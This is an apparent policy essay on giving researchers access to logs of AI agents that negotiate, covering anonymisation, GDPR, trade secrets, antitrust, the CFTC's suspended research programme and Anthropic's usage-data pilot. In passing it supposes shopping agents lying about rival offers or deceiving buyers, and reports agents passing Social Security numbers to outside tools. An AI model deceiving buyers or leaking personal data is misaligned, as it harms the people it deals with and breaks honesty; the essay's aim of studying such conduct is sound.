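Requiring every agent to identify itself everywhere would help researchers but also make people easier to track. If every request carried a permanent code for the person the agent acts for, sites could combine their records of what that person buys, reads and asks about. A code for the operator reveals less about the user when the operator has many customers. If a company has a million customers, its code shows only that the user is one of them, but a programmer who runs a private agent at home could be identified from the operator code alone.

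Sites could also treat declared agents worse than people. A shop might hide discounts from agents or charge them more, much as sites have disabled features for unfamiliar browsers. Logs would then show agents paying more than people, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that agents bargain badly.

Small developers would probably find it hardest to comply. Publishing a key is easy, but a site that accepts only keys already on its list would turn away a new company's agent however well it behaved. If card networks or large delivery networks had to approve agents, those firms would become gatekeepers. Requiring proof of the exact software an agent runs would be even more restrictive. Educated Guesswork objects to earlier proposals of this kind because they would let sites exclude any browser they had not approved. The same system could exclude people who modify an open model for their own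 use.

A universal rule would also work least well on the operators that researchers most need to find. A firm that runs both sides of a market to inflate its sales can omit the credential and pass as a person, or obtain two credentials and pass as two separate operators. Sites could prevent the first only by making people prove they are human, which would also burden everyone who doesn't use an agent.

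These objections are weaker for agents that make binding deals. Chan and colleagues considered identifiers most justified where the stakes are high, and suggested that companies that let AI systems make payments could try them first. A marketplace could give each operator a new random code in every dataset it releases. Researchers could then exclude deals between agents with the same operator without learning its name or tracking it across datasets. They would still miss an operator that had registered twice.

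## Privacy and commercial secrecy

Replacing an operator's name with a random code does not remove the personal information that makes up much of the rest of the log. An agent can bargain better if it knows its principal's circumstances, so people may tell it things they would never tell a shop. Suppose Dana told her shopping agent that she had lost her job, needed a laptop by Friday for interviews, and couldn't carry anything heavy because of a back injury. The start-up's log would then contain all of this, along with her $480 limit and her address.

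Agents can also pass personal details to other companies. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built AUDAGENT, a tool that monitors an agent's data traffic and compares it with the agent's privacy policy. They found that many agents, including some built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process Social Security numbers through outside tools.

A log can also contain facts about people with no relationship to the company that keeps it. If the shop's agent mentioned that the owner was clearing stock because of an illness, Dana's start-up would have a statement about the owner's health. The owner never accepted the start-up's terms and may not know it exists. Zheng and colleagues model a privacy policy as a list of the data a company collects from its own users, which doesn't cover what an agent learns about the other side.

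Asking for consent would leave researchers with a small sample, because both sides of a negotiation would have to agree. If 30% of buyers and 30% of sellers agreed, independently of each other, researchers could use only 9% of negotiations. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because people who agree may give their agents different instructions from people who refuse.

### Why two-sided records are harder to anonymise

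Usually only the user and the company have a copy of a chatbot conversation, so removing names and distinctive details can make it hard to tell whose conversation it was. In a negotiation between agents, the other party has its own record and can use it to find the matching entry in an anonymised dataset.

Suppose the start-up publishes its logs without names or addresses. One entry describes a used laptop with a new battery that sold for $405 at 2:12 p.m. on 3 March. The marketplace's public page for that laptop names the repair shop and gives the time of the sale. Dana posted a review under her own name saying she paid $405. Anyone who compares the log entry, the page and the review can identify both the repair shop and Dana.

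The shop can find Dana's entry without the review, since it knows what it sold, when, for how much and to whom. From the entry it can learn that she would have paid $75 more, is out of work and has a back injury. If the dataset also included the seller's log, Dana could learn that the shop would have accepted $350.

The start-up could publish less precise data. Suppose people buy 10,000 used laptops on the marketplace in a month, and the dataset gives only the month, one of five screen sizes and one of ten $50 price bands. If sales were spread evenly, each combination of screen size and price band would cover 200 laptops. However, $430 and $405 are in the same band, so the data would no longer show the shop's concession.

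Even this would not hide Dana from the shop if the dataset included every offer. With *N* sales, *t* types of laptop, *b* price bands and *r* offers in each negotiation, each description would match an average of *N*/(*t* × *b*^*r*) sales. That average is two sales with three offers but 0.002 with six, so almost every six-offer negotiation would be unique. Real offers cluster around common prices, so ordinary negotiations would have more matches than the average and unusual ones might have none. Long negotiations, which contain the most evidence about cooperation, are therefore the hardest to anonymise.

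Deleting one side's messages protects privacy only partly, because the other side's replies can reveal what the deleted messages said. If Dana's agent replied "I'm sorry to hear about the owner's illness", a reader could tell that the deleted message had mentioned the illness.

### Legal grounds for sharing logs in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. It doesn't protect information about companies, but a log of two companies' agents interacting can still contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, gives the example of a firm that collects taxi locations to plan routes. The locations are also data about the drivers, because the firm can see when they take breaks. A log of supplier negotiations could similarly show how well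 an employee instructs the company's agent.

A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract with the person, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. The start-up's contract with Dana lets it use her data to buy a laptop. The start-up has no contract with the shop's owner, so it would probably have to rely on a legitimate interest to use the owner's data.

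The GDPR makes some allowances for research. It treats research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, provided there are safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Researchers who get data from someone other than the people concerned may not have to inform each person if doing so would take disproportionate effort. This exemption could apply to the shop's owner. Dana's back injury is health data, which requires a further ground, such as explicit consent or a research provision in EU or national law. Her job loss gets no extra protection, although she might mind its disclosure more.

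In April 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on how these rules apply to scientific research and took comments until 25 June, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. The research allowances make it easier for a willing company to share its logs but don't require any company to do so.

### The EDPB's tests for anonymous data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company that successfully anonymised its logs could share them much more freely. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July, explain how to tell whether data are anonymous. The final rules may differ, because the consultation ran until 30 October and the EU was also discussing changes to the GDPR that touched on the definition of personal data, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

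Under the draft, someone can identify a person without learning their name, by distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" may identify exactly one person. The table applies the draft's three tests to the published record of Dana's purchase, using the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* for the linkage test.

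| Test | Data pass if | Dana's record |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | They contain no unique combination of details about one person | Fails, because no other sale has the same item, price and time |
| No Linkage | Nobody can link them to another dataset about the same person | Fails, because the shop's sales records and Dana's review match it |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from them | Fails, because the shop can infer what Dana would have paid |

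Data that pass all three tests are anonymous, and further analysis may show that data failing one are anonymous too, for example if a unique record offers no realistic way of singling out the person. But Dana's record would let the shop quote her a higher price next time, which is the kind of different treatment the EDPB means.

The inference test allows general findings. An analyst can apply it by comparing what someone could learn about Dana from the released data with what they could learn from the same data without her record. Suppose a study finds that agents whose principals have a deadline accept higher prices. The shop might guess that this applies to Dana, but it could make the same guess if the study had left her out, so the finding doesn't count as information about her.

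Averages and totals can still expose individuals when the groups are small. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and another report shows that five of them together earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. Similarly, if a marketplace published buyers' average price limit every week and only one buyer left the group, the change in the average could reveal that buyer's limit.

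A dataset is anonymous only if no one in it is identifiable. Otherwise, the holder has to treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the identifiable part separately. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identifying people. For example, an agent could easily search thousands of reviews and listings for a $405 laptop, which would be tedious for a person.

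The draft is more favourable to research under controlled access, because the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Anonymous to whom*, calls this the most significant change from the regulators' 2014 opinion. In another of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify the patients.

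A university could be in the same position. If the start-up kept the names and the university stored the logs securely, probably nobody with access would have the shop's sales records. But if the start-up published the logs, every buyer and seller in them could look for their own deals. The case for giving logs to approved researchers is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing them, even when the files are identical.

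A university that analysed the logs on the start-up's behalf would have to treat them as personal data if they were personal data for the start-up. A contract that forbids researchers to identify people doesn't count as a legal prohibition for the EDPB, which accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures.

The start-up would also have to tell Dana who receives her data, even if the recipients couldn't identify her, because the EU's top court judges this duty from the position of the company that collects the data. The start-up would need a legal basis for the anonymising too. The EDPB presumes that the original basis still applies only if anonymising is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes, which may not be true when a company prepares old purchase logs for a university.

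### Trade secrets and confidentiality terms

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold logs. Suppose a manufacturer's agent buys 10,000 valves a year at $92 each and may pay up to $100. A supplier that learned this limit from a log could try to charge up to $80,000 more a year. The log might also contain the agent's instructions, which rivals could copy or exploit, and the supplier's discounts, which its other customers could demand.

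Logs of agent-to-agent interaction could qualify for trade-secret protection. EU and US law both broadly require that the information isn't generally known, that it has value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The last condition makes companies cautious, because sharing logs freely could weaken a later claim against someone who misused them. But a company can usually share a secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection, so trade-secret law is a weak reason to refuse every researcher, even though it is a good reason not to publish the logs.

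The company that has a log often doesn't own all the secrets in it. For example, a manufacturer whose agent negotiates with a supplier's agent can waive confidentiality for its own price limit but not for the supplier's discounts. If the manufacturer's agent runs on a model rented from a developer, the developer's contract may require it to keep the manufacturer's prompts confidential. The developer would then need the manufacturer's permission to share a log, and the manufacturer might need the supplier's.

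Confidentiality terms can also prevent a log from being kept. Zheng and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't retain the data of customers who choose its "zero data retention" option. Firms with the most sensitive negotiations have the strongest reason to choose such an option, so a developer's stored logs probably under-represent them.

### Terms that restrict research

Researchers who collect data without a company's help may breach its terms of service, because many sites forbid automated collection, or scraping, of their public pages. A university may reject a project that breaches these terms even when the breach isn't a crime.

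Model developers' terms can restrict how researchers analyse logs they already have. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted systems that infer people's emotions. A researcher who used one of these two companies' models to label frustration in a sales manager's replies might therefore break the terms, although labelling an agent's replies the same way would presumably be allowed.

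Davidson and colleagues found that the terms differed widely between companies and were often so vague that researchers had to guess what they meant. The terms also change at irregular intervals, so a method allowed when a study begins could be forbidden before it ends. Online platforms have also reduced researchers' access to data, and some no longer let researchers share it for peer review. A study of agents' logs under such terms would be hard to check because reviewers would see the results but not the negotiations behind them.

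### Sharing logs among competitors

Competition law can make sharing a log risky even when everyone recorded in it consents. If rival suppliers learned each other's current and minimum prices, they could stop undercutting each other without an explicit agreement. Competitors who exchange such information can break the law in the EU and the US, and prosecutors accused RealPage of enabling a similar exchange of landlords' private data.

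Recent logs are the most dangerous to publish because they would help rivals detect secret discounts. Suppose two suppliers each earn $1,000 a week while both keep their prices high, and one could earn $1,500 by secretly offering discounts. The discounts would bring in an extra $500 if the other supplier found out and cut its own prices after a week, but an extra $13,000 if that took six months. Publishing logs every week would therefore remove most of the reason to offer discounts, and customers would pay more.

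Giving logs to a university doesn't by itself create an antitrust problem, because a university doesn't compete with the suppliers. The risk comes from what the university publishes or passes on. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies' guidance for health care treated surveys of prices and costs as safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of it. The agencies have withdrawn that guidance, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees safety, but they would still be a sensible minimum for published results.

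In a market with only three suppliers, no average could meet the five-firm condition. Researchers might then have to publish how often agents made concessions and leave out the prices.

### The CFTC's research programme

A complaint about secrecy stopped research at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The CFTC's data can link trades to the accounts that made them, including those of high-speed trading programs. Its economists and visiting academics used the data for research.

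Two of their papers studied such programs. The CFTC's chief economist, Andrei Kirilenko, co-wrote one on the profits of high-frequency traders. In the other, Adam Clark-Joseph, then at Harvard, examined whether fast traders place small orders to test how the market will react. Themis Trading's *Why Did The CFTC Suspend Their Visiting Academic Research Program?* (2013) notes that both papers used data that traced trades to individual users, which most outside research on such trading lacked.

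In December 2012, lawyers for CME Group, which runs the exchanges that supplied much of the data, complained to the CFTC. Their letter said CME's customers were concerned that the agency had shared data with people who were not its employees, according to a Reuters report quoted in Themis Trading's *The Influence Of The For Profit Exchanges* (2013). The law bars the CFTC from disclosing traders' positions and trade secrets. CME alleged that outsiders might be able to infer firms' trading strategies from the published research.

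The CFTC reviewed the complaint for two days, then shut down the research programme and banned its economists from publishing or presenting papers, according to the *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014), written by the agency's internal watchdog. The public learned of the suspension in March 2013. CME's role emerged in April, after Reuters obtained the letter through a freedom-of-information request.

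The CFTC's chairman had asked the inspector general in January 2013 to investigate. The final report, dated 21 February 2014, had four main findings:

- The law allowed the CFTC to use confidential trading data for economic research.
- There was not enough evidence to conclude that anyone had misused or disclosed the data illegally.
- The CFTC had such weak controls on the use and removal of data that nobody could rule out misuse. The same weakness may have existed across the agency.
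- It was reasonable to check whether readers could work out a trader's identity or a trade secret from a paper, but the checks took far too long.

Some later accounts are more favourable to the researchers than these findings justify. Themis Trading's *Good Data Bad Data Part II* (2014) reports that the inspector general found no laws had been broken. Zwirb, in *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress*, quotes a 2015 summary in which the inspector general's office called the complaint an "unsubstantiated allegation". That description is accurate, but the 2014 report found that poor controls made it impossible to confirm or rule out the allegation. If the CFTC had recorded who opened and copied each file, it might have answered CME in days.

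Meanwhile, the number of economists in the programme fell from 39 in December 2012 to 11 in January 2014, according to Themis Trading. By the time of the inspector general's report, the CFTC had approved only seven of the 24 papers that were awaiting approval in February 2013. Some of the delayed papers contained no confidential trading data. An unnamed professor told Themis that similar research had stalled at the SEC and that some young academics had trouble finding jobs because they couldn't publish. This is only one person's account, but long delays would plausibly hurt young academics' job prospects.

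The CFTC's management strongly disagreed with the inspector general's approach, but it promised faster reviews and allowed five more papers by the end of March 2014. In a follow-up published on 13 January 2016, the inspector general found progress, but also found that the economics office restricted potentially controversial research and had no consistent process for approving papers (CFTC Office of the Inspector General, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2016). The inspector general recommended restoring the visiting scholars programme, setting standard deadlines for reviews and ending bans on topics relevant to the agency's work.

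Outside academics are working with the CFTC's data again. The CFTC's *Collaboration with Researchers* lists 12 current affiliates and says strict confidentiality rules apply. These projects usually pair academics with the agency's own economists, so an outsider needs a topic that also interests the CFTC.

CME had a commercial interest in the outcome because high-frequency traders were among its customers. Themis, a brokerage that often criticises such traders, suspected that CME wanted to protect them from unwelcome findings. No direct evidence supports this, and CME's concern about trading strategies was reasonable enough that the inspector general supported a check before publication. But while this concern could justify reviewing papers that used confidential data, it could not justify stopping papers that used none.

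### How far redaction, delay and gated access help

The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, an independent group of finance experts, argued in its 2013 statement *Restricting Access to Regulatory Data* that the CFTC needed to restrict only recent data, because older data could show how markets work without revealing current strategies. This argument also applies to agents' logs, but some information in them stays sensitive much longer than the rest.

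| Information | Measure that helps most | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's job loss and injury | Redaction, and access only on a secure system | Her agent may have repeated them in its messages; delay helps little |
| The shop's $350 minimum | Delay until the laptop has sold | The shop may use the same pricing rule for its next laptop |
| The start-up's instructions | Gated access (limited to approved researchers) | The instructions may stay in use for years |
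| A supplier's discounts | Delay until the contract ends | Some contracts last for years |
| Rivals' current prices | Delay, and averages across many firms | Some markets have too few firms |

Each measure also makes the logs less useful for research. If the start-up removed Dana's deadline from the log, researchers might mistake her agent's quick acceptance of $405 for cooperation rather than urgency. Replacing the details with a category such as "has a deadline" would keep most of the information researchers need and reveal less about her.

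Delay matters more for language models than for futures. A year-old log may describe models that few people still use, and Affonso's games show that cooperation can change sharply between versions. Old logs would still let researchers check whether laboratory tests had predicted how the models of that time behaved. To warn about current models, researchers would need gated access to recent logs.

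Researchers can make access easier by requesting only the data they need. Kirgis and colleagues point out that different questions require different parts of a log. For example, a study of what an agent can do may need only its actions, while a study of whether it cheated also needs its full instructions. A marketplace could let researchers calculate how many negotiations end in a deal without showing them any messages or price limits. To find out whether agents lie about rival offers, researchers would need the messages and search results, but not the principals' names or addresses.

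Together, these measures answer most of the privacy and secrecy objections to giving logs to approved researchers, though not to publishing full transcripts. Logs from small markets and logs full of health details are harder cases, and a company may reasonably refuse to share them. Someone also has to redact the logs, run the secure system and check papers before publication, and a start-up with ten employees may not be able to afford that work.

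Privacy protections can't reassure a company that worries about what researchers might find. A marketplace that learned its own agents routinely deceived buyers could face lawsuits no matter how well it protected their names. If that company also controls access, it can approve harmless projects and delay awkward ones, citing confidentiality each time. Fixed deadlines and a ban on rejecting papers for their conclusions would make this harder, especially if someone other than the company decided what was confidential.

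## How outsiders have gained access, and proposals for more

Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, found no public example of an AI company sharing usage data with outside researchers. Two years later, Anthropic published early results from three outside groups that had studied people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

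### How Anthropic's pilot worked

The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A researcher writes questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether Claude pushes back, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. It groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each cluster. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers receive only the descriptions and counts.

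The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company chose groups it already knew and whose expertise it lacked. All the conversations date from April and May 2026. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using a sample that came only from people who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

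| Partner | Sample | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out one question that Anthropic removed entirely, because its wording had probably produced misleading clusters.

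The partners chose their own research questions. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners were free to publish, even if the findings were inconvenient for Anthropic. They had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft. Anthropic then asked them to correct some descriptions of the tool in the drafts. It has published the exact outputs the partners received, so anyone can repeat their analysis.

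Anthropic's employees read every cluster before sharing it. When a cluster involved misuse, they withheld descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards but shared most descriptions of what those users were trying to do. Redaction rates were low, but a study of agents that trick each other could lose much more to redaction, because its most useful clusters might describe ways around a model's safeguards.

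These terms gave the partners real independence once they had joined the programme. But Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which clusters to release. It could also decline to work with a group again if it disliked that group's findings.

### What grouped answers can measure

Nobody reads the conversations behind the clusters, so a badly worded question can produce wrong results that are hard to notice. Anthropic's teams deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. Outside partners couldn't do that because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from people who agreed to donate them in return for free use of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

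On WildChat, the partners could compare Claude's answers with the text of the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real traffic.

Questions about cooperation would be especially prone to error. If a question about what went wrong in each conversation doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault even in a good conversation. Its descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so it may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". When Anthropic checked the tool in 2024, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. That check covered only conversation topics, so there is no published error rate for judgments about how a model behaved.

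Anthropic advises researchers not to use the size of open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, even though roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A study of cooperation should therefore count answers to multiple-choice questions, such as whether an agent lowered its price, and use the clusters to see what kinds of concessions agents made.

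### The privacy audit

Anthropic gave the data to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London before publishing it. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to try to identify users or otherwise violate Anthropic's privacy threat model, which sets out the attacks the data should withstand.

The attacker in the threat model is a competent person who has everything Anthropic published, anything else a member of the public could obtain, and the most capable AI models. The attacker might try to link someone to their conversations, infer a sensitive fact about them, expose a small group, or uncover a company's secrets. Anthropic judges each release by the three tests in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymous data.

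The Imperial team could not identify any users and found no violation of the threat model, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions.

This is good evidence that the published clusters protect individual users from outsiders. It is weaker evidence that clusters of trade records would protect individuals, because the threat model doesn't cover attackers with their own private records of a deal, such as the shop that sold Dana her laptop. Large clusters would still hide her among other buyers, but an audit of trading data should consider attackers who took part in the trades.

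Removing small groups from a table may not hide them either, because readers can sometimes work out a missing figure by subtraction, as in the EDPB's example of the sixth engineer's salary. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to one of the disclosures in its threat model. In a market with three suppliers, the missing entry could be a recognisable firm.

### What the pilot leaves out

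The pilot included only people on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans. It excluded organisations on Team and Enterprise plans and customers that use Claude through the API. This left out much of the trade between agents, because start-ups that run shopping agents and firms that build agents to negotiate with suppliers usually use a model through an API. Even if both agents in Dana's laptop sale had run on Claude, neither would have been in the sample, though a person who asked Claude.ai for help with a purchase could have been.

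Adding API customers would not be enough, because Insights samples individual conversations. Suppose pairs of Claude agents held a million negotiations, each recorded as two conversations, one per agent, and Anthropic sampled 0.25% of all conversations. The sample would contain about 5,000 of these two million conversations but both sides of only about six negotiations.

One agent's log includes the messages it received, so Claude could use it to judge whether both agents lowered their demands. But the log wouldn't include the other agent's instructions or price limit, and separate totals for buyers' and sellers' agents wouldn't show which instructions were paired. If a share *a* of buyers' agents and a share *b* of sellers' agents were told to bargain hard, the share of negotiations in which both were told to do so could be anywhere from max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) to min(*a*, *b*). If *a* and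 *b* are both 50%, the range is from none to half of the negotiations. Researchers therefore couldn't tell whether agents compromised even when both had been told to bargain hard.

To study both sides, Anthropic would have to redesign the tool around negotiations. It could sample whole negotiations, match the two logs by a shared identifier such as an A2A task ID, and have Claude read them together. If the agents ran on different developers' models, one developer would have to share its log with the other, or both would have to give their logs to a third party.

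Researchers would also need better data than WildChat for testing their questions, because every WildChat conversation has a person on one side. Anthropic's Project Deal transcripts would be a good choice because they have agents on both sides, and researchers could check Claude's answers against the participants' interviews and minimum prices.

Even without these changes, Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided how far it can expand it.

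### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

EU law gives some researchers a route to company data that doesn't depend on an invitation. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers the largest online services. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, explains much of the process in notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. A request works as follows:

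1. The researchers check that the law covers the service. The European Commission has to have designated it as a very large platform or search engine, which requires about 45 million monthly users in the EU. It has designated about 25 services, including social networks and shopping sites.
2. They decide whether they need public or non-public data. For public data, such as posts anyone can read, they use Article 40(12) and apply to the company. For non-public data, which would include most logs of agents, they use Article 40(4).
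3. To get non-public data, they show that they qualify. They must work at an academic institution, which can be outside the EU, and be free of commercial interests. They also need a data management plan, an assessment of the privacy risks and adequate security. The study has to concern a systemic risk to the EU, and the data must not be publicly available by other means.
4. They apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The one in their own country can help assess the application, but the one in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For most of these companies, that country is Ireland. A study of three platforms needs three applications.
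5. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator decides whether to make them.

A study of whether shopping agents mislead buyers could plausibly qualify as research on a systemic risk, because consumer protection is one of the interests the Act covers. A comparison of how often two models cooperate probably wouldn't qualify unless the researchers tied it to such a harm.

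What counts as data is also unclear, because neither the Act nor the detailed rules under it define the word (Annabell 2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*). Platforms tend to take it to mean anonymised totals in datasets they have already defined, but researchers studying negotiation need the messages themselves.

Researchers also have to request records they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that these are superficial so far. If a company's systems don't label which conversations were with another agent, a researcher may not know how to ask for them.

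#### Which AI services the law covers

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). ChatGPT, whose search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, has new duties that include giving researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

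The designation may cover only part of the data researchers want. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, describes it as applying to ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversations. If a ChatGPT agent searched for a laptop and then haggled over the price, researchers might be able to request records of the search but not of the negotiation. Before the designation, Nicholas had raised the possibility that chatbot conversations count as private communication, which would put them outside Article 40. Because the Commission designated ChatGPT itself, the decision doesn't appear to cover agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

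No designated service appears to exist mainly to let agents trade or talk with each other. Such a service could grow very large without reaching the threshold, because the Act counts people and organisations as users, not the agents they run. On Moltbook, for example, agents far outnumbered their owners.

Ordinary shopping sites may be more promising targets for data requests. Amazon's store is a designated platform, and Amazon has shown that it can recognise some agents that don't identify themselves. A researcher could request records of those agents' visits, although most would show purchases at listed prices rather than bargaining.

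The route to non-public data opened in October 2025, but coordinators had not approved any requests by 16 September 2026, according to Bruns. They go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. Many applications for public data have also failed or are still waiting for a decision. The law may still work despite this poor start, since the first approvals would give later applicants a model to follow.

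### What each proposal would provide

Each proposal for wider access would produce different data, and each gives someone the power to refuse.

| Proposal | Data it could provide | Who would pay | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Volunteers' requests and the messages their agents sent or received | Researchers, and companies that build export tools | Users; sites that block the software |
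| Gated transcripts | Full messages and instructions from a limited number of negotiations | The company that redacts and hosts them | That company; the other side, if it has a confidentiality agreement |
| Secure rooms | Counts and estimates from full logs, possibly from both sides | Data holders, or whoever funds a neutral host | Either side's data holder |
| Agent visibility measures | Agents' identities and more complete logs | Operators and developers | Operators, unless a law or contract binds them |
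| Incident reporting | Detailed records of failures | Companies that report, and whoever investigates | Companies that don't report, if reporting is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers' internal records, for auditors only | Large AI developers | Congress, by not passing it; developers, for records auditors don't need |

### Data donation

Users can donate records to researchers by downloading and sending them, by letting researchers collect them through a company's API, or by installing a browser extension that copies what appears on the screen. Donation avoids many of the privacy problems of company-run sharing because donors consent, but the other party to a negotiation has not consented.

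Donated records may leave out the other agent's messages, much as Nicholas notes that Facebook let users download their comments but not the posts they were commenting on. Donors may also be unrepresentative, since people who can and will export a file may instruct their agents differently from other customers.

A browser extension can solve the first problem if the service displays the other agent's messages. The second matters less for comparisons between donors, such as whether agents on one model lie more often than agents on another. Researchers could also run a free shopping agent for people who agree to share its logs, much as WildChat did with a chatbot. They would have the instructions, the search results and every message on the buyer's side. The purchases would be real, though the users might care more about saving money than most shoppers do.

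Companies can still block the collection. Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political adverts they saw, citing its terms and a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission responded that the order did not forbid the project. Nicholas recommends that lawmakers protect researchers who collect data in good faith with users' permission.

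### Gated transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that developers redact transcripts and show them to independent evaluators under controlled conditions. Their recommendation is for test logs, but the same approach could extend to deployment logs. Researchers would then see the offers, claims and threats that Anthropic's pilot reduced to categories.

People from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, read agents' messages at OpenAI in August 2026. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they had six days on site and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

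A redaction right that broad is a serious weakness in any gated arrangement. Almost everything in a private log is non-public, so the company could remove almost anything, whether or not it did. A better agreement would list the permitted grounds for redaction, as Anthropic's did, and have someone independent settle disputes. It would also set deadlines for reviews, given how long they delayed papers at the CFTC.

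Companies object that competitors could use leaked transcripts to copy their models. The concern has some basis, since researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a capable chatbot for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that people had shared online. But a researcher who reads a few hundred transcripts on a company's premises, and can't copy them, creates little such risk.

Researchers may sometimes be able to trade detail for more data. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with different amounts of data, computing power and access to a model's internal workings. Data and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped one of the model's responses for another.

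Goyal and colleagues did not test access to logs, but a similar trade-off seems likely. A large set of records without messages would help researchers study how often agents reach deals, but not whether they lie.

### Secure rooms

In a secure room, sometimes called a data clean room, the data stay on a protected system and researchers send their code there to run. A researcher could write a program using invented logs, have it run on the real ones and receive only the results, after they had been checked. If a neutral host held logs from two operators, the program could match both sides of each negotiation without either operator seeing the other's log.

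The results themselves can reveal secrets, especially if researchers ask many slightly different questions. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each result. For a count, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × *k*/ε, where *k* is the most records any one party contributes and ε sets the strength of protection, with smaller values giving more protection.

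With ε at 0.5, protecting a shopper who took part in one negotiation needs noise of about 3, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000. Protecting a supplier that took part in 500 needs noise of about 1,400. The method therefore works much better for consumers than for large firms. Including at most 20 negotiations per firm would reduce the noise to about 57, but would give the busiest firms less weight in the results.

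Researchers who see only results also can't tell when their program has misread the logs, as happened with some questions in Anthropic's pilot. The host could let them read a small random sample inside the room, without taking copies, and keep a record of every file they open.

The hardest problem is getting two companies to take part. Neither has much to gain from paying for a system that might show its agents deceiving customers. A public research funder could pay for the host, but operators with the most to hide could still stay out unless a law or a marketplace's rules required them to contribute.

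### Visibility measures and incident reports

Some proposals would first ensure that useful records exist. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Together, these could preserve the model version, messages and tool calls that many operators now fail to record or soon delete.

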